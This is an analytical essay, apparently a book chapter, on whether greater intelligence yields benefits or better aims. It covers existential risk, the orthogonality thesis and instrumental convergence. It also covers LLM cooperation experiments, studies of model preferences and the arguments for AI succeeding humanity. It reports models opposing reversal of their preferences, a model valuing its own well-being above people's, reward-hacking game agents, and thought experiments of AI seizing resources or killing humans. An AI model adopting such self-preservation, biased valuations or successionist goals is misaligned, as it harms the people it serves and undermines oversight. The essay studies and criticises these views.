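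The effect on the whole economy was smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, and called the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The 0.3 percent measures spending on the buildings and equipment and would have been the same if the computers had been useless, so it is not really a benefit of machine intelligence.

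GDP also misses some benefits. A correct diagnosis that spares a patient three unnecessary operations could lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, would expect the benefits to come slowly, so small effects in 2026 are weak evidence about 2045. Those small effects do show that a machine can become much better at thinking without making people's lives much better straight away.

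### The existential risk paradox

The bottlenecks that delay benefits also delay harm, but not equally. Somebody who wants to cure a disease needs volunteers, safety trials and official approval, none of which are needed to spread one. Extra intelligence might therefore speed up destructive projects more than useful ones, because they involve less waiting for permission.

Klotz argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the danger comes from general intelligence itself, not only from a few malicious people. General intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that has it, which he calls the "existential risk paradox". Humans have acquired several ways to destroy themselves, nearly all in the last century, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Horseshoe crabs have never endangered themselves this way. Klotz thinks artificial general intelligence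 could repeat the pattern much faster.

He also argues that this danger would remain even if AI were well aligned, meaning it had the aims people want it to have. A mind that can greatly change its surroundings may be unable to foresee the effects.

The history of refrigerators supports him. Early models used poisonous gases that sometimes leaked and killed people, so around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 other chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Good aims had not prevented the problem, but people used their intelligence to discover it, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out.

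It matters whether a more intelligent mind's foresight would keep up with its power. A superintelligence would presumably predict much better than we do, but chaos would still limit how far ahead it could forecast some systems. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the system a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 doublings, or 40 days. There may be no similar limit on how much such a mind could disrupt the system.

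A well-aligned machine could still know that its foresight was poor and act cautiously. It could release a new chemical in one valley before using it everywhere, or leave it in the laboratory. Klotz is right that good aims would not remove the danger, but he gives no reason to think they would fail to reduce it.

He also speculates that we may hear nothing from other civilisations because intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. We would also expect silence if Mayr was right that such species hardly ever evolve, so the silence is weak evidence of how long they last.

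### Have other species endangered themselves?

Traits other than intelligence can also destroy their bearers. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when natural selection drives a population to extinction. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams described one way this could happen in *Runaway evolution to self-extinction under asymmetrical competition* (1994). In their model, larger animals take food from smaller ones, so being slightly larger than rivals is always an advantage and average size keeps rising. But the same land can feed fewer large animals than small ones, so the population shrinks as average size rises, and under some conditions it dies out.

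Something similar has happened in the laboratory. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by gathering in large groups, in which some cells turn into tough spores. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed normal bacteria with cheaters. The cheaters produced more than their share of the spores in mixed groups but did badly alone. In some mixtures, they spread until the whole population died.

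Klotz could reply that these are mathematical models and small populations in flasks, while humans endanger their entire species. But the oxygenation of the early Earth was on a larger scale: more than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product of photosynthesis that was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds died out. Klotz mentions the oxygen only as an achievement that made later life possible.

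The oxygen may have endangered the cyanobacteria too. Robert Kopp, Joseph Kirschvink and colleagues argued in *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth* (2005) that the oxygen destroyed the methane that had been keeping the planet warm, causing an ice age that reached the tropics. Organisms that lived on sunlight and liquid water must have suffered under the ice. The cyanobacteria survived, though, and the timing of these events is still disputed.

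These cases refute the claim that intelligence is the only trait that endangers those who have it. Klotz's narrower claim, that no other species has created risks to itself on a comparable scale, is harder to refute, though we know too little about long-extinct species to be sure it is true. Intelligence seems unusual in producing so many different threats so quickly. It is also unusual in letting a species notice what it is doing and agree to stop, which cyanobacteria could not do when they were producing oxygen.

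### Natural and human-made risks

If intelligence creates some dangers and removes others, we need to compare them. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* had survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction in any year is μ, the chance of surviving T years is about e^(−μT).

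If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 per century, the chance would have been about 10 percent, so the risk is probably below that too. The method covers every natural danger, including those nobody has thought of, because our ancestors lived through all of them.

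It can't be used for dangers that our ancestors never faced. The best-known figures for those dangers are from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. They cover existential catastrophes, which he defines as extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
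| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI with aims that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, nearly all of the danger comes from things that only an intelligent species could make. The human-made figures are Ord's personal judgements, and he says they could easily be wrong by a factor of about three. But even if the total were a hundred times too high, human-made risks would still be more than 15 times as great as natural ones. This comparison supports Klotz better than the horseshoe crabs do.

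It applies to only one century, though, and a species can last for thousands. If humanity faced only a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would survive for about a million years on average. If it also faced a 1 in 6 risk every century, it would have only about a 16 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years. But if it faced the 1 in 6 risk just once, then used what it had learned to halve the natural risk permanently, it would survive for about 1.7 million years on average, longer than if it had never been intelligent enough to endanger itself.

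Intelligence could shorten or lengthen our species' life, depending on whether the dangerous period ends. Klotz thinks intelligence creates such risks faster than it provides ways to control them. That describes the last hundred years fairly well, but one century is not much evidence about the future.

### Moving an asteroid

Klotz considers the most compelling objection to his argument to be that only an intelligent species could deliberately stop a mass extinction. He answers that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can.

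NASA's DART test in 2022 was a first step toward deflecting asteroids. The spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circled a larger one roughly every 12 hours. NASA had said in advance that it would count a change of at least 73 seconds in the orbit's duration as a success. The collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes.

Dimorphos was never going to hit Earth. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide, which would make it roughly 240,000 times as massive as Dimorphos, and moving something that size would take far more force or many years of warning. Astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids that come near Earth, and none of them is expected to hit us in the next century. Intelligence can therefore help only a little here, because if Ord is right, eliminating the danger from asteroids would prevent a catastrophe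 that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to steer one towards it. But a malicious government would have quicker weapons available.

### Breaking codes and replacing them

A closer example came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies had told the American government first, and said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

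Someone who finds such a weakness can report it, giving banks and hospitals time to replace the old codes before criminals can read their messages, but a thief with the same ability could use it to read those messages. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others may soon be able to do so too, whatever those companies keep secret.

Extra intelligence helps the attacker more than the defender here. Finding the flaw takes almost nothing but thinking, so a more intelligent machine can do it much faster. Repairing the damage means updating huge numbers of computers, phones and bank machines, many of which belong to people who have never heard of the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to the newer standards, but only to the first half of 2027. Updates also can't protect messages that a spy has already copied and kept.

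## Does more intelligence bring better aims?

A machine that finds a flaw in a code might report it or exploit it, depending on what the machine, or whoever controls it, is trying to achieve. If greater intelligence reliably improved an agent's goals, much of the case for a millionfold increase would follow from that alone. A mind far more intelligent than ours would be far better at deciding what to do, and we could safely let it decide.

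*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes an unspoken assumption about AI similar to the idea that more intelligence brings better aims. Bostrom gives the best-known reason to doubt this idea.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph on which intelligence and goals can vary separately. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

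He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argues that this skill can serve any goal. In the same way, a better satnav finds faster routes for burglars as well as ambulance drivers.

Even if a sufficiently intelligent mind acquired moral beliefs, they wouldn't necessarily change what it wanted. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, and if he was right, moral beliefs alone wouldn't change the mind's aims. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on this view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that nothing in it worked like a belief or a desire.

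Bostrom also separates intelligence from being reasonable in a broader sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it would be true even if 999 out of every 1,000 superintelligences turned out to be kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then reasoning as if they had shown hostile AI was likely.

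Bostrom also thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was plausible in 2012, because a programmer can define pi in a few lines of code and nobody can define human welfare. But companies now train AI models on enormous amounts of human writing rather than programming goals into them, so it is no longer obvious which goal would be easier to produce.

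### Why almost everyone would want to be cleverer

A person who wants to eradicate malaria and a person who wants to spread it would both be more likely to succeed if they were more intelligent, so both have a reason to want more intelligence. This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving their own minds.

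So if a superintelligence devoted itself to becoming more intelligent, that would not be evidence that intelligence is good. Charities and kidnappers both want money, and we don't conclude that money is good for its own sake. (The philosopher Nick Land, who rejects the orthogonality thesis, sees much more significance in a mind's drive to improve itself.) People, too, may want to be cleverer only for what it would bring them, so Bostrom imagined his gifted musicians in solitary confinement, where greater ability would bring them no fame or money.

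Not every agent has a reason to want more intelligence. Someone with reliable expert advisers may not need much of her own, and thinking takes time and energy. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, because it has less need for it once settled.

### Could a mind question everything except its goals?

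Many philosophers have thought that we can discover moral truths by reasoning. If so, a better reasoner should discover more of them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use a similar thought against the standard argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Its premises are that a superintelligence would be beyond our control and that it could have any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

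To escape our control, a machine would need the kind of general intelligence we have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But people can also ask whether a goal is worth having, and a machine that surpasses us in nearly every field of thought should be better at answering that question too.

Müller and Cannon discuss a well-known story about a computer whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that it needs a secure supply of electricity, and perhaps that the safest way to win is to kill all humans. To think of this, it has to consider the world beyond the board. An adult playing chess with a small child can do the same, and may decide to lose so that the child enjoys the game. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the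 program could realise that it can't win once someone switches it off, but could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

In a summary of his 2024 paper *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. This seems to offer some support for the idea that intelligence improves people's aims, since the scientists' intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish families, and needed no unusual insight to oppose Hitler. Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. Hermann Göring scored 138 on an IQ test that a psychologist gave to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg.

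### The paperclip maker's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answers Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but doubts that it would often change them.

If a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider protecting ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching goals would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its present goal.

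An intelligent machine can sometimes have reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. In return, it promises to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees at once because that way there will be more paperclips, not because it has gained any moral insight.

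Häggström's argument works well for an agent with one fixed goal that it understands perfectly, but people are seldom like that. Bostrom gives the example of someone who may not like children now but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Häggström attributes much of our changeability to confusion about what we want, and says that the closest human equivalent to his machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. He may be right, but advanced AI could be as confused as we are. He also admits that it is slightly circular to assume that a superintelligence could have such a stable goal, since that is part of what he is defending.

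Häggström describes the possibility, suggested to him by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, that reflection leads minds towards one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they started. This lies between the view that a superintelligence could keep any goal and the view that all superintelligences would reach the same one. If Armstrong's suggestion is right, more intelligence would change an agent's aims without necessarily improving them, and the designers' choice of starting point would be crucial.

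### Does moral belief motivate by itself?

For intelligence to guarantee good aims, Häggström thinks three controversial claims must all be true:

1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind can find out which things these are (he calls this moral cognitivism).
3. Any sufficiently intelligent mind that knows what is right will act on it (a strong form of moral internalism).

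Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. About 65 percent of those who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, but only 41 percent favoured internalism, and 45 percent rejected it. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The real share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Internalism matters most in this dispute. Suppose an argument convinces a woman that eating meat is wrong, and she then orders lamb. Internalists say that if she really believes eating meat is wrong, she must feel at least some reluctance. Opponents of internalism think she could believe it and feel none. If they are right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth without being motivated to act on any of them.

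Even if the internalists are right, some reluctance may not be enough, since the woman still orders the lamb. Dung has a deeper objection. Most internalists accept that there could be a professor of ethics who gave excellent moral advice and didn't care about morality. They deny only that she was making real moral judgements. If a superintelligence wrote that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, they could likewise say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

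Müller and Cannon could answer that a mind which can't make real moral judgements is missing something, so it isn't superior to us in every field. But this wouldn't stop it from predicting our behaviour or outwitting us, and it would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it a superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis therefore survives this objection if we take it as a claim about the ability to achieve goals.

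It is unclear how likely such a mind is. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected with learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its mind. Dung replies that today's methods give some evidence against this. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some results and not others, and they can make it very skilful at pursuing almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without playing the game as its designers intended. But such games require only narrow skills, and Dung accepts that a superintelligence's abilities might be harder to combine with just any reward.

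### Cleverer people cooperate more when it pays

Philosophical arguments can show which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but not which are common. One way to investigate this is to compare how people of differing intelligence treat others when they could gain by being selfish.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that groups of more intelligent people cooperated more in the long run. According to the working paper, they tested university students in Britain and invited those with higher and lower scores to separate sessions two days later, without telling them why. In all, 792 people took part in the different versions of the experiment.

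In the main version, pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. If both defected, each earned 25. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two students who always cooperated would each earn 192 points on average. If one student defected in the first round and both defected from then on, the first to defect would earn an average of 125.

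In the first five games, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the higher-scoring groups were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower-scoring groups about 40 percent. The lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, apparently losing sight of their strategy to gain two extra points. In other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups kept to their agreements equally well.

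The higher scorers don't seem to have been kinder. When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, cooperation was generally low in both groups, although it rose in one higher-scoring session. In a questionnaire after the experiment, the two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was the right thing to do. Intelligence apparently helped people see that cooperating would earn them more, and keep cooperating. This still benefits other people too, since a player of any given ability earned about 3 points more per round in a mixed session than in a lower-scoring one.

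The benefit may depend on players not knowing how clever their partners are. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a later experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that people cooperated less when they knew each other's intelligence scores, because the more intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower scores. A superintelligence would always know that its partners were less able.

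### Models that reason more and give less

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found what looks like the opposite in AI. Their main test was a public goods game for four players, each with 100 points. A player could keep the points or put them all into a common fund, where they were doubled and split equally among the four. If everyone contributed, each player ended up with 200 points instead of 100. But a player who contributed got back only 50 points from her own 100, so she would have earned more by keeping them, whatever the others did.

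Li and Shirado asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose 100 times, and it contributed 96 times. When they made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed only 33 percent of the time. They then compared ordinary models with versions designed to reason before answering:

| Developer and models | Contributions out of 100, ordinary model | Contributions out of 100, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
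| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

Groups of four models also played for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of it. But groups of only o1 earned less than a fifth as much as groups of only GPT-4o.

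The experiments on people and models conflict less than they seem to, because in both, better reasoning served the goal of earning points. In a game played once, contributing always leaves the contributor with fewer points, so a good planner who wants points will keep them. In Proto's repeated games, defecting in one round could reduce cooperation in later rounds, so the same planner would cooperate. Li and Shirado's instructions didn't tell the models to earn as many points as they could, but models trained to solve problems may well have treated that as the goal.

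This doesn't explain why o1 did so badly over ten rounds. Part of the reason may be that Li and Shirado had not told the models in advance that the game would be repeated. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran a 15-round game in which seven copies of a model could see what had happened in earlier rounds and pay to reward or punish each other. Most reasoning models still gave less than ordinary models. Ordinary models contributed between 14 and 19 of their 20 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5 and 13. The reasoning model o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, though its groups earned the least at the highest reasoning setting.

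So repetition alone doesn't explain the difference between people and models. The students in Proto's study played in pairs and could respond directly to each other's moves. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing hurts cooperators and cheaters alike. Li and Shirado also varied how much a model deliberated, while Proto and colleagues compared people of different ability. A better human parallel may be an earlier experiment in which people who took longer to decide gave less, although researchers still dispute what that result means.

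These models are now well behind the best. The difference between developers may be the most useful result. Reasoning cut contributions by 98 percentage points in Google's models but by only 6 in Anthropic's, which suggests that the effect of extra reasoning depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

### What larger models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then checked whether a single ranking could explain each model's answers.

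Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge gave more consistent answers, and their preferences were more alike. The largest models almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The more capable models' preferences were better in some ways and more worrying in others. These models were generally less favourable to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. They were also more opposed to having their own preferences reversed, as Bostrom would predict, although the experiment didn't show any model resisting a change. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

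Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences converged because the models had learned from much of the same text. If so, the convergence is little evidence that reason leads to moral truth.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) challenged the finding about consistency. Someone who prefers a mild painkiller to a cinema ticket should also prefer a better painkiller to the same ticket. To test models for this kind of consistency, Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared them with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it over the alternative.

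| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3 percent | 58.2 percent |
| Mini | 54.1 percent | 74.3 percent |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3 percent | 58.6 percent |

Reasoning made the models more consistent, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. Even in the best result, about a quarter of the comparisons were inconsistent. Another study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), found that models' preferences changed substantially with the setting in which people used them, especially on subjects such as self-preservation and who should bear a harm.

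These results make today's models look less like Häggström's paperclip maker. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying models' mistakes. They gave models the same tasks many times and measured what share of the error was random rather than consistent. That share grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. In one family of models, the larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Such accidents could still kill people, and random mistakes on science questions are only indirect evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

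Larger models seem to know more about morality. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested one family of models on judgements about values in 14 languages, and accuracy generally rose with size. The smallest model was right only 52.6 percent of the time. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' and people's responses to moral dilemmas, and found that making a model ten times larger reduced the gap between their answers by about 21 percent. If that trend continued, a model a million times larger would be about 76 percent closer to human opinion, though not necessarily closer to the moral truth, since people can be wrong.

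The positions language models take don't reliably change with size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared larger and smaller models in three families and found no systematic link between size and willingness to endorse limits on human rights. Training after the initial stage seems to matter more. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions, and found that this training shifted their values in directions that varied by model. So a developer can change what a model favours without making it larger, which is roughly what we would expect if intelligence and goals can vary separately.

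## Should humanity welcome more intelligent successors?

Even if developers learned to build superintelligent machines with good aims, they would still have to decide what place to leave for people. Some thinkers say AI should eventually replace humanity. Successionism is the view that this would be good, or at least acceptable. It puts more weight on the value of intelligence than any other position in this debate, because many successionists think a great enough mind could make up for the end of our species.

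### Machines, posthumans and handover

The journalist Sigal Samuel describes AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026) quotes her definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* and objects that the term hides a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over, provided they are transformed versions of ourselves and not separate machines.

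Torres divides this programme into two steps: create or become a new species, then let it replace ours. People who accept the first step but reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this view implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

A merged species could certainly end ours, as Torres says, but it is less clear that it would. People spend a lot of money preserving pandas and medieval cathedrals, and few get rid of their parents once their parents retire. But people have also wiped out many species they had nothing against, by taking their land. Anyone who hopes for coexistence has to explain what would protect us.

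It also matters how a species ends. If every living person freely chose Kurzweil's enlargement of the brain, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone dying. Someone could welcome that and still be horrified at the prospect of machines killing all eight billion people.

A milder proposal is that people survive but AI makes the important decisions, which supporters and critics call handover.

Public statements don't always make clear which of these the speaker wants. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and passes control to the main software. Musk didn't say what should happen to people afterwards, but Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took the post as a call to replace our species.

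The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis claims that "man evolved to mine the silicon" (quoted in Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*). But natural selection doesn't plan ahead, so it can't have produced us for the sake of computer chips.

### Sutton's predictions and his hopes

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He made a four-part argument about succession to Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from 2025:

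1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. The first premise describes the present and the other three are predictions. Someone who dreads succession could accept all four premises. Patel accepted them without thinking that every such future would be good.

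"Inevitable" is probably too strong. Governments have no common plan for the world, but they still agreed to phase out the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The fourth premise also doesn't distinguish capability from power, since people could refuse to give a very intelligent machine any power.

Separately, Sutton thinks we should be proud, because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years and building one would be a great success. He also asks us to take the universe's point of view, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He says intelligent creatures have so far reproduced without understanding how their children's minds work, whereas designers will understand the minds they build and so be able to improve them.

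A transition can be important without being good, as when an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs. Sutton's contrast between children and designed minds also fits today's AI poorly. Developers train models on huge amounts of data and can't fully explain the results, so in this respect they are still rather like parents.

Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much say over who controls states or atom bombs, and that he is open to change because he considers the world "pretty bad" as it is. Patel said that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes,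 and that he would want to know which kind to expect.

Having little control is also a poor reason to give up what control remains. A tenant with no say in how the landlord runs the building can still object to its demolition.

Near the end, Sutton said that change should be voluntary. This condition is attractive, but it fits badly with his prediction. He expects succession because nobody has the authority to prevent it, so it would presumably go ahead whether or not most people agreed.

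### Land and the growth of intelligence

Nick Land gives intelligence a larger role than Sutton does. He thinks its growth is the source of value, so a mind that does nothing except become more intelligent is doing the most worthwhile thing possible. His defenders start from Bostrom's observation that agents with almost any goal would benefit from more intelligence and resources. They add that in a long competition, minds that want these things for their own sake will outgrow minds that spend their resources on something else.

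For example, two machines could start with equal capacity. One reinvests all its gains in itself and doubles its capacity each year. The other diverts half of its gains to making paperclips, so it grows by only 50 percent a year. After 20 years, the first has about 1,050,000 times its original capacity and the second about 3,300 times, so the first is more than 300 times as powerful.

But a patient machine that wants to make paperclips could also reinvest everything for 20 years and make them later. Competition rewards machines for investing, whatever they ultimately want, so competition doesn't show that growing intelligence would become their final goal.

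Winning also does not show that the winner is better. Grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels across most of England, partly because they carry a virus that kills reds but seldom harms greys. Nobody thinks this makes grey squirrels more valuable. Winners can even destroy themselves, as the cheating soil bacteria did.

Land's defenders need a further reason for calling the result good, and they say that growing intelligence is the only process we know of that creates new value. A universe full of paperclips would be worthless, on this view, because paperclips produce nothing new. But if a coral reef has any value, then intelligence isn't the only source of new value, since reefs existed long before anything very intelligent. And if intelligence matters because of the new things it creates, it is valuable as a means, whereas Land needs it to be valuable in itself.

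One of them defines "value" as whatever the most intelligent agent available finds interesting. By that definition, if the superintelligence that loves counting grass were the most intelligent agent, a well-trimmed lawn would be more valuable than friendship.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for a "worthy successor", a posthuman mind so capable and morally valuable that we would rather it determined the future than we did. His main requirements besides intelligence are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience.

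Faggella uses the word "potentia" for what such a mind would increase, roughly all the powers that living things use to survive and develop. Shapiro (2026), who used to hold a similar view, interprets the word as "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He says Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

Faggella's requirement that a successor be conscious rules out a universe run by a vast intellect that feels nothing. But neither of his two traits guarantees that the successor would enjoy its existence or treat anyone well.

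Faggella interviewed the British cosmologist Martin Rees about Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The episode, *Martin Rees*, is part of Faggella's podcast series on worthy successors and is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Nobody has a reliable test for whether machines meet that condition, so people might step aside for machines that only seem conscious, and there might soon be nobody left to notice the mistake.

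Some successionists would prefer a measurable quantity, such as complexity. A standard measure of complexity is Legg and Hutter's K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A page of random letters has a higher K than a page of Shakespeare, because English has patterns that allow a shorter program to produce it. A successor that maximised K would therefore fill the universe with noise. Nobody has defined "potentia" precisely enough to maximise it, which is the only reason it avoids this problem.

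### Would a more intelligent mind count for more?

In some arguments for succession, the premise is that a machine is more intelligent and the conclusion is that it matters more. The conclusion is about moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. A dog has some moral status and a stone has none.

Shelly Kagan argues in his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* that animals count morally, but less than people do, because people have more developed mental capacities, such as the ability to make long-term plans. On this view, beings with more developed capacities than ours could count more than we do. If moral status rose in proportion to ability, a mind a million times more capable than ours would count as much as a million people, and 8,000 such minds would count as much as all of humanity. If each doubling of ability instead added one person's worth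 of status, the same mind would count as much as about 21 people.

Kagan isn't committed to either formula. He also thinks status depends on several capacities, so a mind could be a million times better at achieving goals without having a million times as much of the others. The graded view also seems to have the awkward implication that a brilliant woman counts for more than her less clever brother. Kagan suggests that in practice we should recognise only a few broad levels of status, with all people on the same one.

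Other philosophers, many of them influenced by Kant, hold that all persons, meaning all beings that can reason about how to act, count equally. John Rawls compared this equality to being inside a circle, since a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge. On this view, once a being can reason well enough to be a person, reasoning a million times better adds nothing to its status. Defenders of the view need to explain why there isn't a second, higher threshold that gives superintelligences a status above ours.

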